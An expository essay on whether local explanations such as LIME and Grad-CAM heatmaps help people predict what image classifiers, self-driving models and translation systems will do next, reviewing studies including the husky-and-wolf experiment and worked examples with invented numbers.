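# Local explanations of self-driving vehicles, image classifiers and machine translation, and whether they help users predict what the system will do next

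## Local explanations and the prediction of new outputs

A local explanation is an account of why an AI system gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why a car braked at a junction or why a program translated a word as it did. Developers explain decisions one at a time because many current systems behave in too many different ways for anyone to summarise. People naturally use these explanations to predict later decisions. If a car braked for a pedestrian at one junction, it will presumably brake for a pedestrian at another. Researchers can test whether such inferences are sound by asking people to predict outputs they have not yet seen.

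### Three systems too varied to summarise

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a list, such as "zebra" or "wolf". It receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, with three colour values for every pixel. Even a small picture of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, each of which means little by itself. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which combine many simple calculations whose settings are learned from examples. Lipton observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the full mapping such a network learns from inputs to outputs may be hard to describe succinctly.

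A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) takes camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory, a list of the car's planned positions over the next few seconds. The model in *nuReasoning* (2026) takes eight camera views from all around the car, at several moments, plus a command such as to follow the lane. The model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) plans six seconds ahead and couples the trajectory to written reasoning. The input is large because each camera image becomes many tokens, the units that a language model reads. In the baseline system of *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025), each image becomes 160 tokens, so eight cameras at four moments would give 5,120. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) rates these models as especially promising for rare and ambiguous scenes, which a summary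 would leave out. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses the semi-autonomous car as an example of a system for which nobody may be able to list all the tests that safety requires.

Machine translation systems now often use a large language model. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry that covers 23 translation directions. For each passage, the system generates a pool of candidate translations, has language models compare them in pairs, and keeps the one that wins the vote. The same sentence therefore has many possible outputs, and users can enter an unlimited number of different sentences.

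### Local, global and post-hoc explanations

A global explanation describes how a system behaves over all its inputs. The difference from a local explanation is easiest to see in a decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, point out that a person can understand the whole of a small tree and so has a global explanation of every prediction it makes. A big tree is too large for that, but the questions that led to one particular answer may still be few enough to follow, and they form a local explanation of that answer. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) gives the usual reason for settling for local explanations, which is that the system's decision boundary, the border between inputs that produce different outputs, is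 too complex to explain globally. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, take a middle course with "cohort" explanations, each of which covers a group of similar inputs and specifies the limits of that group.

A reader can get an explanation directly from a decision tree, but a neural network usually needs one produced after the system is finished, called a post-hoc explanation. Lipton noted that people, too, may explain their decisions through a different process from the one they used to decide, and that these explanations can still be useful. Post-hoc explanations can be if-then rules, sentences or similar past cases. Very often they are feature attributions, which score each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a variable) by how much it contributed to the output. When the scores are drawn as coloured regions over a picture, the result is called a heatmap or saliency map.

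### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two. If a developer trains a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attaches it to a system that makes decisions, its explanations will sound right but may not match how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that plausible but unfaithful explanations could be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads a forecast of reoffending and takes the accompanying reasons at face value.

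They also imagined an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the system is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system works, but a user who trusts the outputs with better-looking highlights will make better decisions. Users' success with an explanation therefore doesn't prove that it is faithful. For forecasting, it matters more that an explanation can exactly match the workings behind one output and still not help the user predict the next.

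The property that would let a user predict a system's outputs is called simulatability. Lipton used the term strictly, to mean that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. No one can do that with a driving VLA. Most later work requires only that a person, or another model standing in for one, can predict the system's outputs.

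Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two ways to measure whether explanations help people predict a system's outputs. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they receive an input, its output and an explanation, and work out what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made both tests stricter. Many explanations reveal the output, since a common format displays the system's predicted probability, so in their forward test people study explanations of some inputs and then predict the outputs for others. They also chose test cases so that the system was wrong as often as right. Otherwise a person could score well by assuming that the system was right and giving the correct label. For the counterfactual test, they supplied the altered input themselves and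 asked people only to predict the system's output for it, which is now the usual form.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets that form out compactly for question answering. Let M be the system, x the original input, y = M(x) its output, e the explanation and x′ the altered input. A predictor P first guesses the new output from x, y and x′ alone, then guesses again with e added:

first guess = P(x, y, x′)  second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

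Any gain in accuracy from the first guess to the second is the explanation's contribution. The predictor can be a language model instead of a human, as in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). Whether an explanation should have to pass such a test is a separate dispute. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability methods should yield claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

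### A braking car, with invented numbers

Two further quantities show how an explanation can be true and still help little. Coverage is the share of inputs to which an explanation applies. Precision is the share of those inputs on which the system does what the explanation suggests. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, put both in terms of the user: how often people think they can predict the model, and how accurate they are when they try. (The formal definitions belong with explanations in the form of rules.)

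Suppose a car brakes at a crossing and displays the reason "pedestrian ahead", and the reason is true in the sense that the car would have driven on if the crossing had been empty. Here is what the same car does in the next 100 scenes.

| | Car brakes | Car does not brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No pedestrian ahead | 20 | 72 | 92 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

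The reason applies to 8 scenes out of 100, so its coverage is 8%. The car brakes in 6 of those 8, so its precision is 75%. The car also brakes in 20 scenes with no pedestrian ahead, which is more than three quarters of all its brakings. Those might be for red lights, cyclists, or a plastic bag misclassified as a solid object, and reading "pedestrian ahead" doesn't help the passenger predict any of them.

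The explanation improves predictions in scenes with a pedestrian but makes little difference over the whole drive. A passenger without it, who has noticed only that the car seldom brakes, could guess "no braking" every time and be right in 74 of the 100 scenes. A passenger who guesses "braking" when there is a pedestrian and "no braking" otherwise is right in 78. The whole gain comes from the 8 pedestrian scenes, where the first passenger is right in 2 and the second in 6. In the other 92 scenes both passengers make the same guesses, though the second may be more confident, having misread "it braked for a pedestrian" as "it brakes only for pedestrians".

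Coverage and precision depend on the scenes the car meets as well as on the explanation. If the car spends its day outside a school, 40 scenes in 100 might have a pedestrian ahead, and coverage would rise to 40% with no change to the car or its display. Dasgupta and colleagues make the same point with an animal recogniser: an explanation that ignores marsupials may be reasonable in North America but not in Australia. The example also assumes that the meaning of "ahead" is clear. If a woman stands on the kerb, facing away from the road, and the passenger cannot say whether the reason applies to her, neither coverage nor precision has a definite value.

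### The argument against forecasting from one explanation

The braking car is a made-up case, and a sceptic needs reasons to think that real systems resemble it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, came closest to supplying them when they warned that most available methods yield, at best, explanations that are "locally reliable but globally misleading". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

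1. Forecasting a new output requires information about how the system behaves away from the explained input.
2. A local explanation constrains the system's behaviour only in some region around that input.
3. In a complex system that region is small, or its edge is unknown, so that most new inputs fall outside it or a user cannot tell whether they do.

If all three hold, a local explanation gives a user little or no reliable basis for forecasting most new outputs.

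Few people would dispute that predicting a new output requires information about other inputs. A record of every calculation behind one braking decision is compatible with any behaviour at the next junction, unless something links the two. People do assume such links. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who is told that income decided the refusal of a loan, then gets a raise and reasonably expects a different answer. The paper limits that expectation to related cases. An explanation about an elderly, frail patient might hold for a similar patient who is less frail, but not for a young one with cancer. An experiment would count against premise 1 if it showed that forecasts improve with an explanation that carries no information about other inputs. For example, a dummy explanation might help as much as a genuine one,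 perhaps because it made people look harder at the case in front of them.

A local explanation that describes only the neighbourhood of one input does not constrain what the system does elsewhere. Suppose a car's software is left unchanged for a scene with a pedestrian at a crossing and for the same scene with the crossing empty, but is replaced with a coin toss everywhere else. "Pedestrian ahead" is still as true an explanation of the braking in the first scene as it was before. For a good cohort explanation, Meng and colleagues require that two models that agree within a region receive the same explanation there, however much they differ outside it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) similarly note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters greatly to a model overall may not matter near a given input, and vice versa.

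But training tends to produce systems that behave in regular ways, unlike a car that tosses coins, so a pattern that appears in one explanation may well appear again. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate with the diagnosis. A developer who saw "patient ID" listed among the reasons for a single prediction would rightly suspect the whole model. So premise 2 holds logically, but it is a much less reliable guide to what people can infer. Evidence against it would be that people who studied explanations of some inputs predicted the system's outputs on quite different inputs better than people who studied the same inputs without explanations.

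Most of the disagreement is about how large the region is in which a local explanation holds, and where it ends. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map. Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Nothing Else Matters*, conceded that even where an explanation is faithful locally, "it is not easy to know what that local region is". Dasgupta and colleagues found the same problem in feature attributions, which sometimes come without any statement of where they hold. In the braking car example, the passenger has a list of scores but cannot tell which of the next 100 scenes they apply to.

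Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, attribute the difficulty to a three-way trade-off between how accurate a simplified account is, how easy it is to understand and how wide an area it covers. They compare it to answering a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but the road that sets off north may double back, and for a long journey the best advice may be to ignore the compass and find the motorway. They then draw a wavy curve that shows how a person's score changes with one variable, and fit straight lines to it around the same point over ranges of different widths. Some of the lines slope up and others slope down. If the person wants a score of −10, the line that matches the curve exactly at the starting point reaches that score where the variable is −2.5, but the true score there is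 91.5. This example has only one variable, whereas a photograph has many thousands.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, however, argue that developers already train systems to have fairly simple decision boundaries, because nobody wants a tiny change in the input to change the output drastically. The region where a local explanation holds would then be larger than sceptics suppose. This is a fair reply to the worry about single pixels, but it is weaker for driving, where the next scene differs from the last by far more than a tiny change. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves accept that a local explanation can answer "what if" questions for someone who knows where it holds.

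Two findings would count against premise 3 for a given system. The first is that an explanation has a stated condition users can check, applies to a large share of the inputs the system receives in use, and has high precision on them. The second is that users can judge which new inputs an explanation fits even when it has no stated condition. Either finding could hold for a loan model with a dozen variables but not for a car with eight cameras.

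## LIME and the classifier that recognised wolves by snow

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is one of the best-known methods for producing feature attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The paper also reports an experiment in which students looked at ten photographs with explanations and worked out how an image classifier told wolves from huskies. The result is among the more encouraging evidence that explanations can help people predict what a system will do, but the classifier was unusually simple.

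### How LIME works

"Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It submits inputs and reads outputs. To explain why a photograph got a high score for "wolf", it goes through five steps:

1. Cut the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Submit every copy to the classifier and record its wolf score.
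4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the wolf score from which patches are visible, with the heavily weighted copies counting most.

The formula has one number for each patch, and those numbers are the explanation. On screen, LIME typically highlights the patches with the largest positive numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a search for the best formula:

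ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the original photograph, f is the classifier and ξ(x) is the resulting explanation. G is a family of formulas simple enough for a person to read, g is one of them, and "argmin" picks the g that makes the bracket smallest. L measures how badly g matches the classifier near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. For L they used a weighted sum of squared errors over all the altered copies:

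L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,  where πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each copy has two forms. The classifier receives z, the altered picture, and the formula receives z′, a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible. D is the distance between the copy and the original, πx(z) is the copy's weight, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) is infinite for any formula that uses more than K patches, which keeps the explanation short. Finding the exact best formula would take too long, so LIME first selects K patches with the lasso, a standard statistical method, and then fits their numbers by least squares.

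In an example with invented scores, the classifier gives a photograph of a husky a wolf score of 0.70. The photograph has three patches, showing snow, trees and the dog's head. Three patches allow only eight copies, so LIME can test them all. If D² is the number of grey patches and σ is about 0.85, each grey patch divides a copy's weight by four.

| Visible patches | Wolf score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
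| Snow, trees, head | 0.70 | 1 |
| Snow, trees | 0.70 | 1/4 |
| Snow, head | 0.90 | 1/4 |
| Trees, head | 0.40 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 0.90 | 1/16 |
| Trees | 0.40 | 1/16 |
| Head | 0.10 | 1/16 |
| None | 0.10 | 1/64 |

The head never changes the score, so its number is 0. Uncovering the snow raises the score by 0.30 when the trees are visible and by 0.80 when they are grey. Copies with visible trees have four times the weight of the same copies with grey trees, so the number for snow is (4 × 0.30 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.40. Uncovering the trees lowers the score by 0.20 when the snow is visible but raises it by 0.30 when the snow is grey, which gives (4 × −0.20 + 0.30) / 5 = −0.10. (This shortcut matches the least-squares answer because LIME has tested every copy and the weight falls by the same factor for each grey patch.) With K = 2 and a constant added, the formula is

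wolf score ≈ 0.42 + 0.40 × snow − 0.10 × trees

where each patch counts as 1 if visible and 0 if grey. For the original photograph this gives 0.72, very close to the true 0.70. In words, the classifier leaned towards "wolf" because of the snow and in spite of the trees.

### The husky and wolf study

Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They chose 20 training photographs so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. They trained a simple statistical model on these, using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. The classifier labelled each of 60 further photographs "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

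The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky on snow a wolf. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

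| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the ten photographs a second time without the explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra look. The set included two telling mistakes, and 12 students had already spotted the snow unaided. Still, a rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the students were much surer of their answer afterwards. Unlike a later husky and wolf experiment, the study didn't ask them to predict the classifier's answers for new photographs, but anyone who had grasped the snow rule could have predicted most of the 60.

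That was possible because the classifier followed one rule everywhere. Unlike the braking car's "pedestrian ahead", the snow rule gives an answer for every case, since the classifier labels any picture without snow a husky. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) warns that a LIME explanation of one input will most likely not generalise to others, and considers it very unlikely that the same factors will matter across many explanations. That seems a sensible default for an ordinary classifier, but the wolf classifier was an exception because its makers had chosen the training photographs so that it would learn a single cue.

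The students also had ten explanations to compare. Ribeiro and colleagues held that one explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, and they proposed a method for picking a small, varied set of cases to show users. A single highlighted photograph would have fit several rules, such as snow, white things or bright patches low in the frame. Even "snow" was slightly wrong, and a student who had settled on it would presumably have missed that a husky on a pale beach might also be classified as a wolf.

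### Random sampling

With 20 patches there are more than a million possible copies, so LIME tests only a sample, and two runs on the same photograph draw different samples. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this, because copies far from the original get little weight. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced much of the instability to those weights. With LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, a single grey patch cuts a copy's weight to about one ten-millionth. A typical copy has ten grey patches and a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰, and only about 2 random copies in 100,000 have fewer than two grey patches. Nearly all the copies therefore have almost no effect on the fit, which is instead dominated by a penalty in the standard software that pulls every number towards zero.

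Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on one photograph with 16,384 copies each time, changing only the random seed, and the two explanations scored below 0.4 on a measure of overlap where 1 means identical. Explanations of tabular data also vary. In *S-LIME* (2021), LIME explained the same breast cancer case 100 times, picking five features each time, and only three features came up consistently. Drawing more samples helps, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (2023), van Busschbach rebuilt the husky and wolf classifier with 30 photographs. LIME again highlighted snow, but the results depended heavily on the sampling settings.

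This fault is largely fixable. LIME draws copies from everywhere and then discounts most of them, whereas Tan and colleagues draw copies close to the original. In tests on 100 photographs, their versions gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies, while LIME at its default width still had an overlap of about 0.4 with more than 2,000 copies. Ten people then rated both kinds of explanation out of 5. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and the new method scored 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the mistake, and the scores were 3.42 and 2.33. These ratings measure plausibility and how much people felt helped, so they don't show whether users could predict the classifier's behaviour any better.

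### The size of the neighbourhood

A stable explanation can still depend on σ. In the three-patch example, suppose σ is so large that all eight copies have nearly the same weight. The number for trees becomes (−0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = +0.05. The classifier and the photograph have not changed, but the explanation now counts the trees in favour of "wolf". A user who relied on this number would expect the score to fall without the trees, but removing them from this photograph would raise it from 0.70 to 0.90.

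*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed the problem mathematically for tables of data. If the model being explained is a straight-line formula, LIME's numbers are on average proportional to how fast the output changes with each variable, as they should be. But the width is hard to set. If it is too large, LIME fits one simple formula to the whole model. If it is too small, only copies almost identical to the original carry any weight, and the formula becomes an uninformative constant. A poor choice can make an important variable disappear from the explanation. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice of width among LIME's limitations, especially for inputs with many variables.

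Researchers have proposed several solutions to this problem. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) proposes sampling around the nearest part of the decision boundary. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues that no single neighbourhood size is right and suggests examining a range. A user who saw the trees' weight change from −0.10 to +0.05 as the neighbourhood grew would at least know not to rely on it.

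*MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) sets the size of the neighbourhood according to the model's behaviour. It divides each variable's range into stretches over which the model's predictions roughly follow a straight line. To explain a case, it gathers all the training cases that fall in the same stretch on every variable and fits a formula to them. It uses no random sampling, so repeated explanations of a case are identical.

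On a model that predicts how long aircraft engines will last, MASALA's average error was about 36, against 67 to 71 for LIME, depending on LIME's width setting. On a model that predicts the temperature at Heathrow Airport, MASALA's error was 0.50. LIME's ranged from 4.66 at its widest setting to zero at its narrowest, but at the narrowest its explanations changed a good deal from run to run.

All these errors were measured only on the explained case. An error of zero means that the formula reproduces an output the user has already seen, which is no evidence about the next case. The method still needs a distance threshold to find the stretches, though Anwar and colleagues argue that its results are much less sensitive to that threshold than LIME's are to its width. Each explanation comes from a region with definite limits on every variable, which is more promising for forecasting because a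 developer could show those limits to users. The experiments don't test whether that would help them.

### How far an explanation reaches

LIME's output includes no such limits. In the three-patch example the formula is off by only 0.02 for the original photograph. If both the snow and the trees are grey, it predicts 0.42 and the true score is 0.10. A user who sees "snow +0.40, trees −0.10" has no way to tell that the formula works in one place and fails in the other. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how well the formula fits the sampled copies and showing users the result. That would warn them of a poor fit, but a single figure for the whole sample cannot show where the fit breaks down. (The same researchers later developed rules called anchors, which do state where they apply.)

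Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, measured how far LIME's explanations reach by using the explanation of one case to predict the model's output for neighbouring cases. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the average error was 0.015 for the flower LIME had explained and 0.132 for its neighbours, almost nine times as large. On medical spending data the increase was smaller, from 0.158 to 0.214. They also found that LIME could give quite different numbers to flowers that were nearly alike. They point out that in a lending system this could mean telling one applicant to raise their income and a very similar applicant to lower it.

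Their own method fits formulas to two resamplings of the same neighbourhood. If a variable raises the output in one formula and lowers it in the other, the method sets its weight to zero. Otherwise, it keeps the smaller of the two weights. This makes the explanation more cautious, so less of it is false for neighbouring cases. On the flowers, the method cut the error for neighbours to 0.052.

Dhurandhar and colleagues could not run this test on photographs explained with LIME's random patches, because the patches of one photograph do not correspond to those of another. LIME's formula for a husky picture does not apply to another picture until a person decides that the highlighted patches are "snow" and looks for snow there, as the students in the wolf study did themselves.

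Another repair keeps LIME's explanation and finds how far around the explained input it holds. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) set a tolerance, for instance that LIME's formula must stay within 0.25 of the model's output. Their program then searches for the largest box around the input in which the formula stays within that tolerance. It queries the model at random points in a trial box, enlarges the box if every point is within tolerance and shrinks it otherwise. Because the program checks only a sample of points, its result is guaranteed with high probability rather than certainty.

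This worked fairly well on credit data with 23 variables. About one explanation for every ten applicants was enough to cover the whole dataset, counting an applicant as covered if the more important 60% of their variables fell inside a box. In at least one case, however, LIME's formula was outside the tolerance even for the applicant it was meant to explain, so there was no box to report. For tables of this size, a local explanation can therefore come with a condition that users can check and that applies to a fair number of other cases. This is evidence against the third premise of the sceptic's argument.

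Photographs are much harder. In an artificial test of the same program, the largest valid box extended 1/d in each direction, where d is the number of variables, because small errors in each variable add up. With one variable the box extended 1 unit, and with 10,000 variables it extended 0.0001. A real classifier may behave differently from that test function, but even a small photograph has far more than 10,000 variables. If its box were anywhere near as narrow, it would contain the original and some copies that look identical to it, but no other photograph a user is likely to take.

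## Heatmaps and people's forecasts of image classifiers

Several later studies asked people to predict a classifier's answers for new photographs, which Ribeiro and colleagues had not asked their students to do with the wolf classifier. Most of these studies used heatmaps. People who studied heatmaps predicted a snow classifier much better than people who had none, and a leaf classifier slightly better. Heatmaps did not help people predict a more ordinary classifier that kept confusing two kinds of fox.

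### Computing a heatmap

Unlike LIME, many heatmap methods use the calculations inside the network. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score for a label changes as each number in the input changes. If f(x) is the "wolf" score for photograph x, the heatmap is

heat = ‖∇f(x)‖

A pixel is hot if making it very slightly brighter or darker would change the wolf score a lot. These heatmaps often look speckled because the gradient can change sharply between neighbouring pixels, so a large important area such as a snowfield appears as scattered dots. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients over many copies of the photograph, each with different random noise added.

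Grad-CAM, the most widely used method, works on a coarser scale. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which turn a photograph into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map records where in the photograph a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last stack in the network and goes through three steps:

1. For each feature map Aᵏ, average the gradient of the wolf score over all positions in the map. The result, αₖ, measures how much that pattern counts towards "wolf".
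2. Multiply each map by its αₖ and add the maps together.
3. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the small grid to the size of the photograph.

As a formula, this is

heat = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

As an invented example, suppose one map responds to snow and has α = 2, and another responds to floppy ears and has α = −1. Over the snow, the maps' values are 0.9 and 0, so the heat is 1.8. Over the dog's head, they are 0.1 and 0.8, which gives −0.6, and Grad-CAM sets that to zero. The user sees a warm area over the snow and nothing on the head, although the ears counted against "wolf". The heatmap doesn't label the warm area, so the user has to work out that snow is the relevant feature.

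### Learning with heatmaps, predicting without them

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to find out whether heatmaps teach users to predict a classifier. After screening out people who failed a practice session, a quiz or an attention check, they analysed about 240 people on each of three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, as in the LIME study. Half of its answers in the experiment were wrong.
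- **Leaves.** The classifier told apart two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes. It seemed to rely on fine details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- **Foxes.** A standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had to tell kit foxes from red foxes. Colin and colleagues chose this pair because the network often confused them, and again half of its answers were wrong.

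Each person did one task in three rounds. In each round they studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. Six groups also saw heatmaps while studying, with a different method for each group. A baseline group saw only the photographs and answers. A control group saw maps of what stands out to the human eye, which a program computed without using the classifier. Nobody saw any map while predicting, though people could look back at the five examples.

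Colin and colleagues scored each method by its utility:

utility = P(a person who studied heatmaps predicts f(x)) / P(a person who studied no heatmaps predicts f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer for a new photograph, whether or not that answer is right. A utility of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. Each figure in the table combines the three rounds.

| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
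|---|---|---|---|
| No map (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative map (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

(Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. Occlusion covers the photograph one square at a time and records how far the score falls.)

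On huskies and wolves, the baseline group predicted 61.6% of the classifier's answers correctly on average, and the Grad-CAM group predicted 82.5%. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant gains. On leaves, the baseline group already predicted 75.2% correctly, and the best methods added almost ten percentage points. On foxes, the baseline group predicted 59.9% correctly, and no heatmap group did better.

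The husky result is evidence against the sceptic. People who had studied explanations of 15 photographs predicted the classifier's answers for other photographs, of different animals in different places, much better than people who had studied the same 15 without explanations. A local explanation may logically constrain the classifier's answers only for inputs similar to the one it explains, but these people used the explanations to draw a sound conclusion about very different inputs.

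The control group's scores support another part of the sceptic's argument, that people need information about how the system behaves elsewhere to forecast a new output. If heatmaps helped only by making people look harder, the uninformative maps should have helped too, and they didn't. Colin and colleagues went further and concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That seems too strong, since the control group's losses were small and it did slightly better than the baseline on the leaves.

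### Why the foxes were harder

The classifier's mistakes alone do not explain the failure on foxes, since half of the answers were also wrong in the husky task and the two baseline groups did about equally well. But one cue accounted for both the right and wrong answers of the husky classifier, so anyone who noticed that it called a wolf on grass a husky could predict its next mistake. The fox network had learned from a huge and varied collection of photographs, and its confusions presumably had many causes, such as pose, lighting or an unusual coat. If so, a heatmap of one misclassified fox would be little help in predicting the next mistake.

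Colin and colleagues tested three other accounts but did not test that one directly. The first was that the fox heatmaps were less faithful. The researchers measured faithfulness by removing the hottest pixels first and recording how quickly the classifier's score fell. The fox heatmaps did not stand out as unfaithful, and on the other two tasks some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. Another account was that the fox heatmaps were too complicated to read. The researchers used the compressed file size of the images as a rough measure of complexity. On the husky task the simplest heatmaps were the most useful, but the fox heatmaps were no more complex than the rest, so complexity could not explain their failure either.

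They favoured a third explanation, that a heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, a user doesn't know whether their length, width or colour made the difference. To test this, they compared the regions that each method highlighted in the two classes, using a program that approximates human judgements of how alike images look. The fox regions scored 0.38 to 0.41 and the husky and wolf regions 0.24 to 0.31, where higher means more alike. Overall, the heatmaps were less useful when the regions looked more alike.

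Integrated Gradients on leaves is an exception to that pattern. Its regions scored 0.411, as high as any of the fox scores, yet its heatmaps gave a significant gain. So there can't be a simple cut-off score above which heatmaps stop helping.

*CRAFT* (2022), by a team that included Fel and Colin, tried to show users what the network was detecting as well as where, on the same three tasks. Its method finds patterns that recur inside the network across many pictures of one class. It shows users small crops that contain each pattern, plus a map of where the pattern occurs in the current photograph. Utility rose to 1.53 on huskies and wolves, where people correctly predicted 97.3% of the network's answers in the second round, and to 1.15 on leaves. On foxes it was 0.87, lower than with any ordinary heatmap. If the missing "what" were the only problem, supplying it should have helped on foxes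 too. This doesn't refute Colin and colleagues, since the crops may have shown the wrong details, but it fits better with the idea that no short list of cues determined the fox network's mistakes.

The crops describe how the network treats a whole class, so they are closer to a global explanation than a local one. On huskies and wolves, people who saw only the crops reached a utility of 1.38, and adding the local maps raised it to 1.53. The local maps therefore helped even when people already had a summary of the classifier's behavior.

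Which heatmap method works best also depends on what the classifier relies on. The plain gradient tied for worst on huskies and wolves but tied for best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that it picks out fine veins but breaks up a broad background such as snow, while Grad-CAM's coarse grid suits the snow but blurs a leaf. Someone who doesn't yet know what a classifier relies on therefore cannot tell which heatmap to trust.

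### Other tests with photographs

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) had already tested a harder and more realistic case in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network detected 20 kinds of object, and 64 people with a technical background predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half of the people also saw heatmaps of those 12 examples, but not of the photograph they had to judge.

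People who saw heatmaps made correct forecasts 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct forecast per 14 photographs. Across all the groups, people were right 79.4% of the time when the network had correctly found the animal, but only 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one that was. They expected the network to be right about two thirds of the time, but it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs in this deliberately difficult set.

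The heatmaps changed what people paid attention to. When people were asked what the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the features named by those who had seen heatmaps were ones a heatmap can highlight, such as ears, legs and outlines, compared with 54.6% for those who had not. But someone who knows that legs matter for "horse" still can't tell from that how far the score will fall when tall grass hides the legs, or whether a visible tail will make up for it. Alqaraawi and colleagues add that a heatmap can't mark the contrast or lighting of a whole picture, which may matter just as much. Heatmaps gave people the least help with missed animals, the kind of error they predicted worst, because the heatmap is nearly blank when there is little evidence to highlight.

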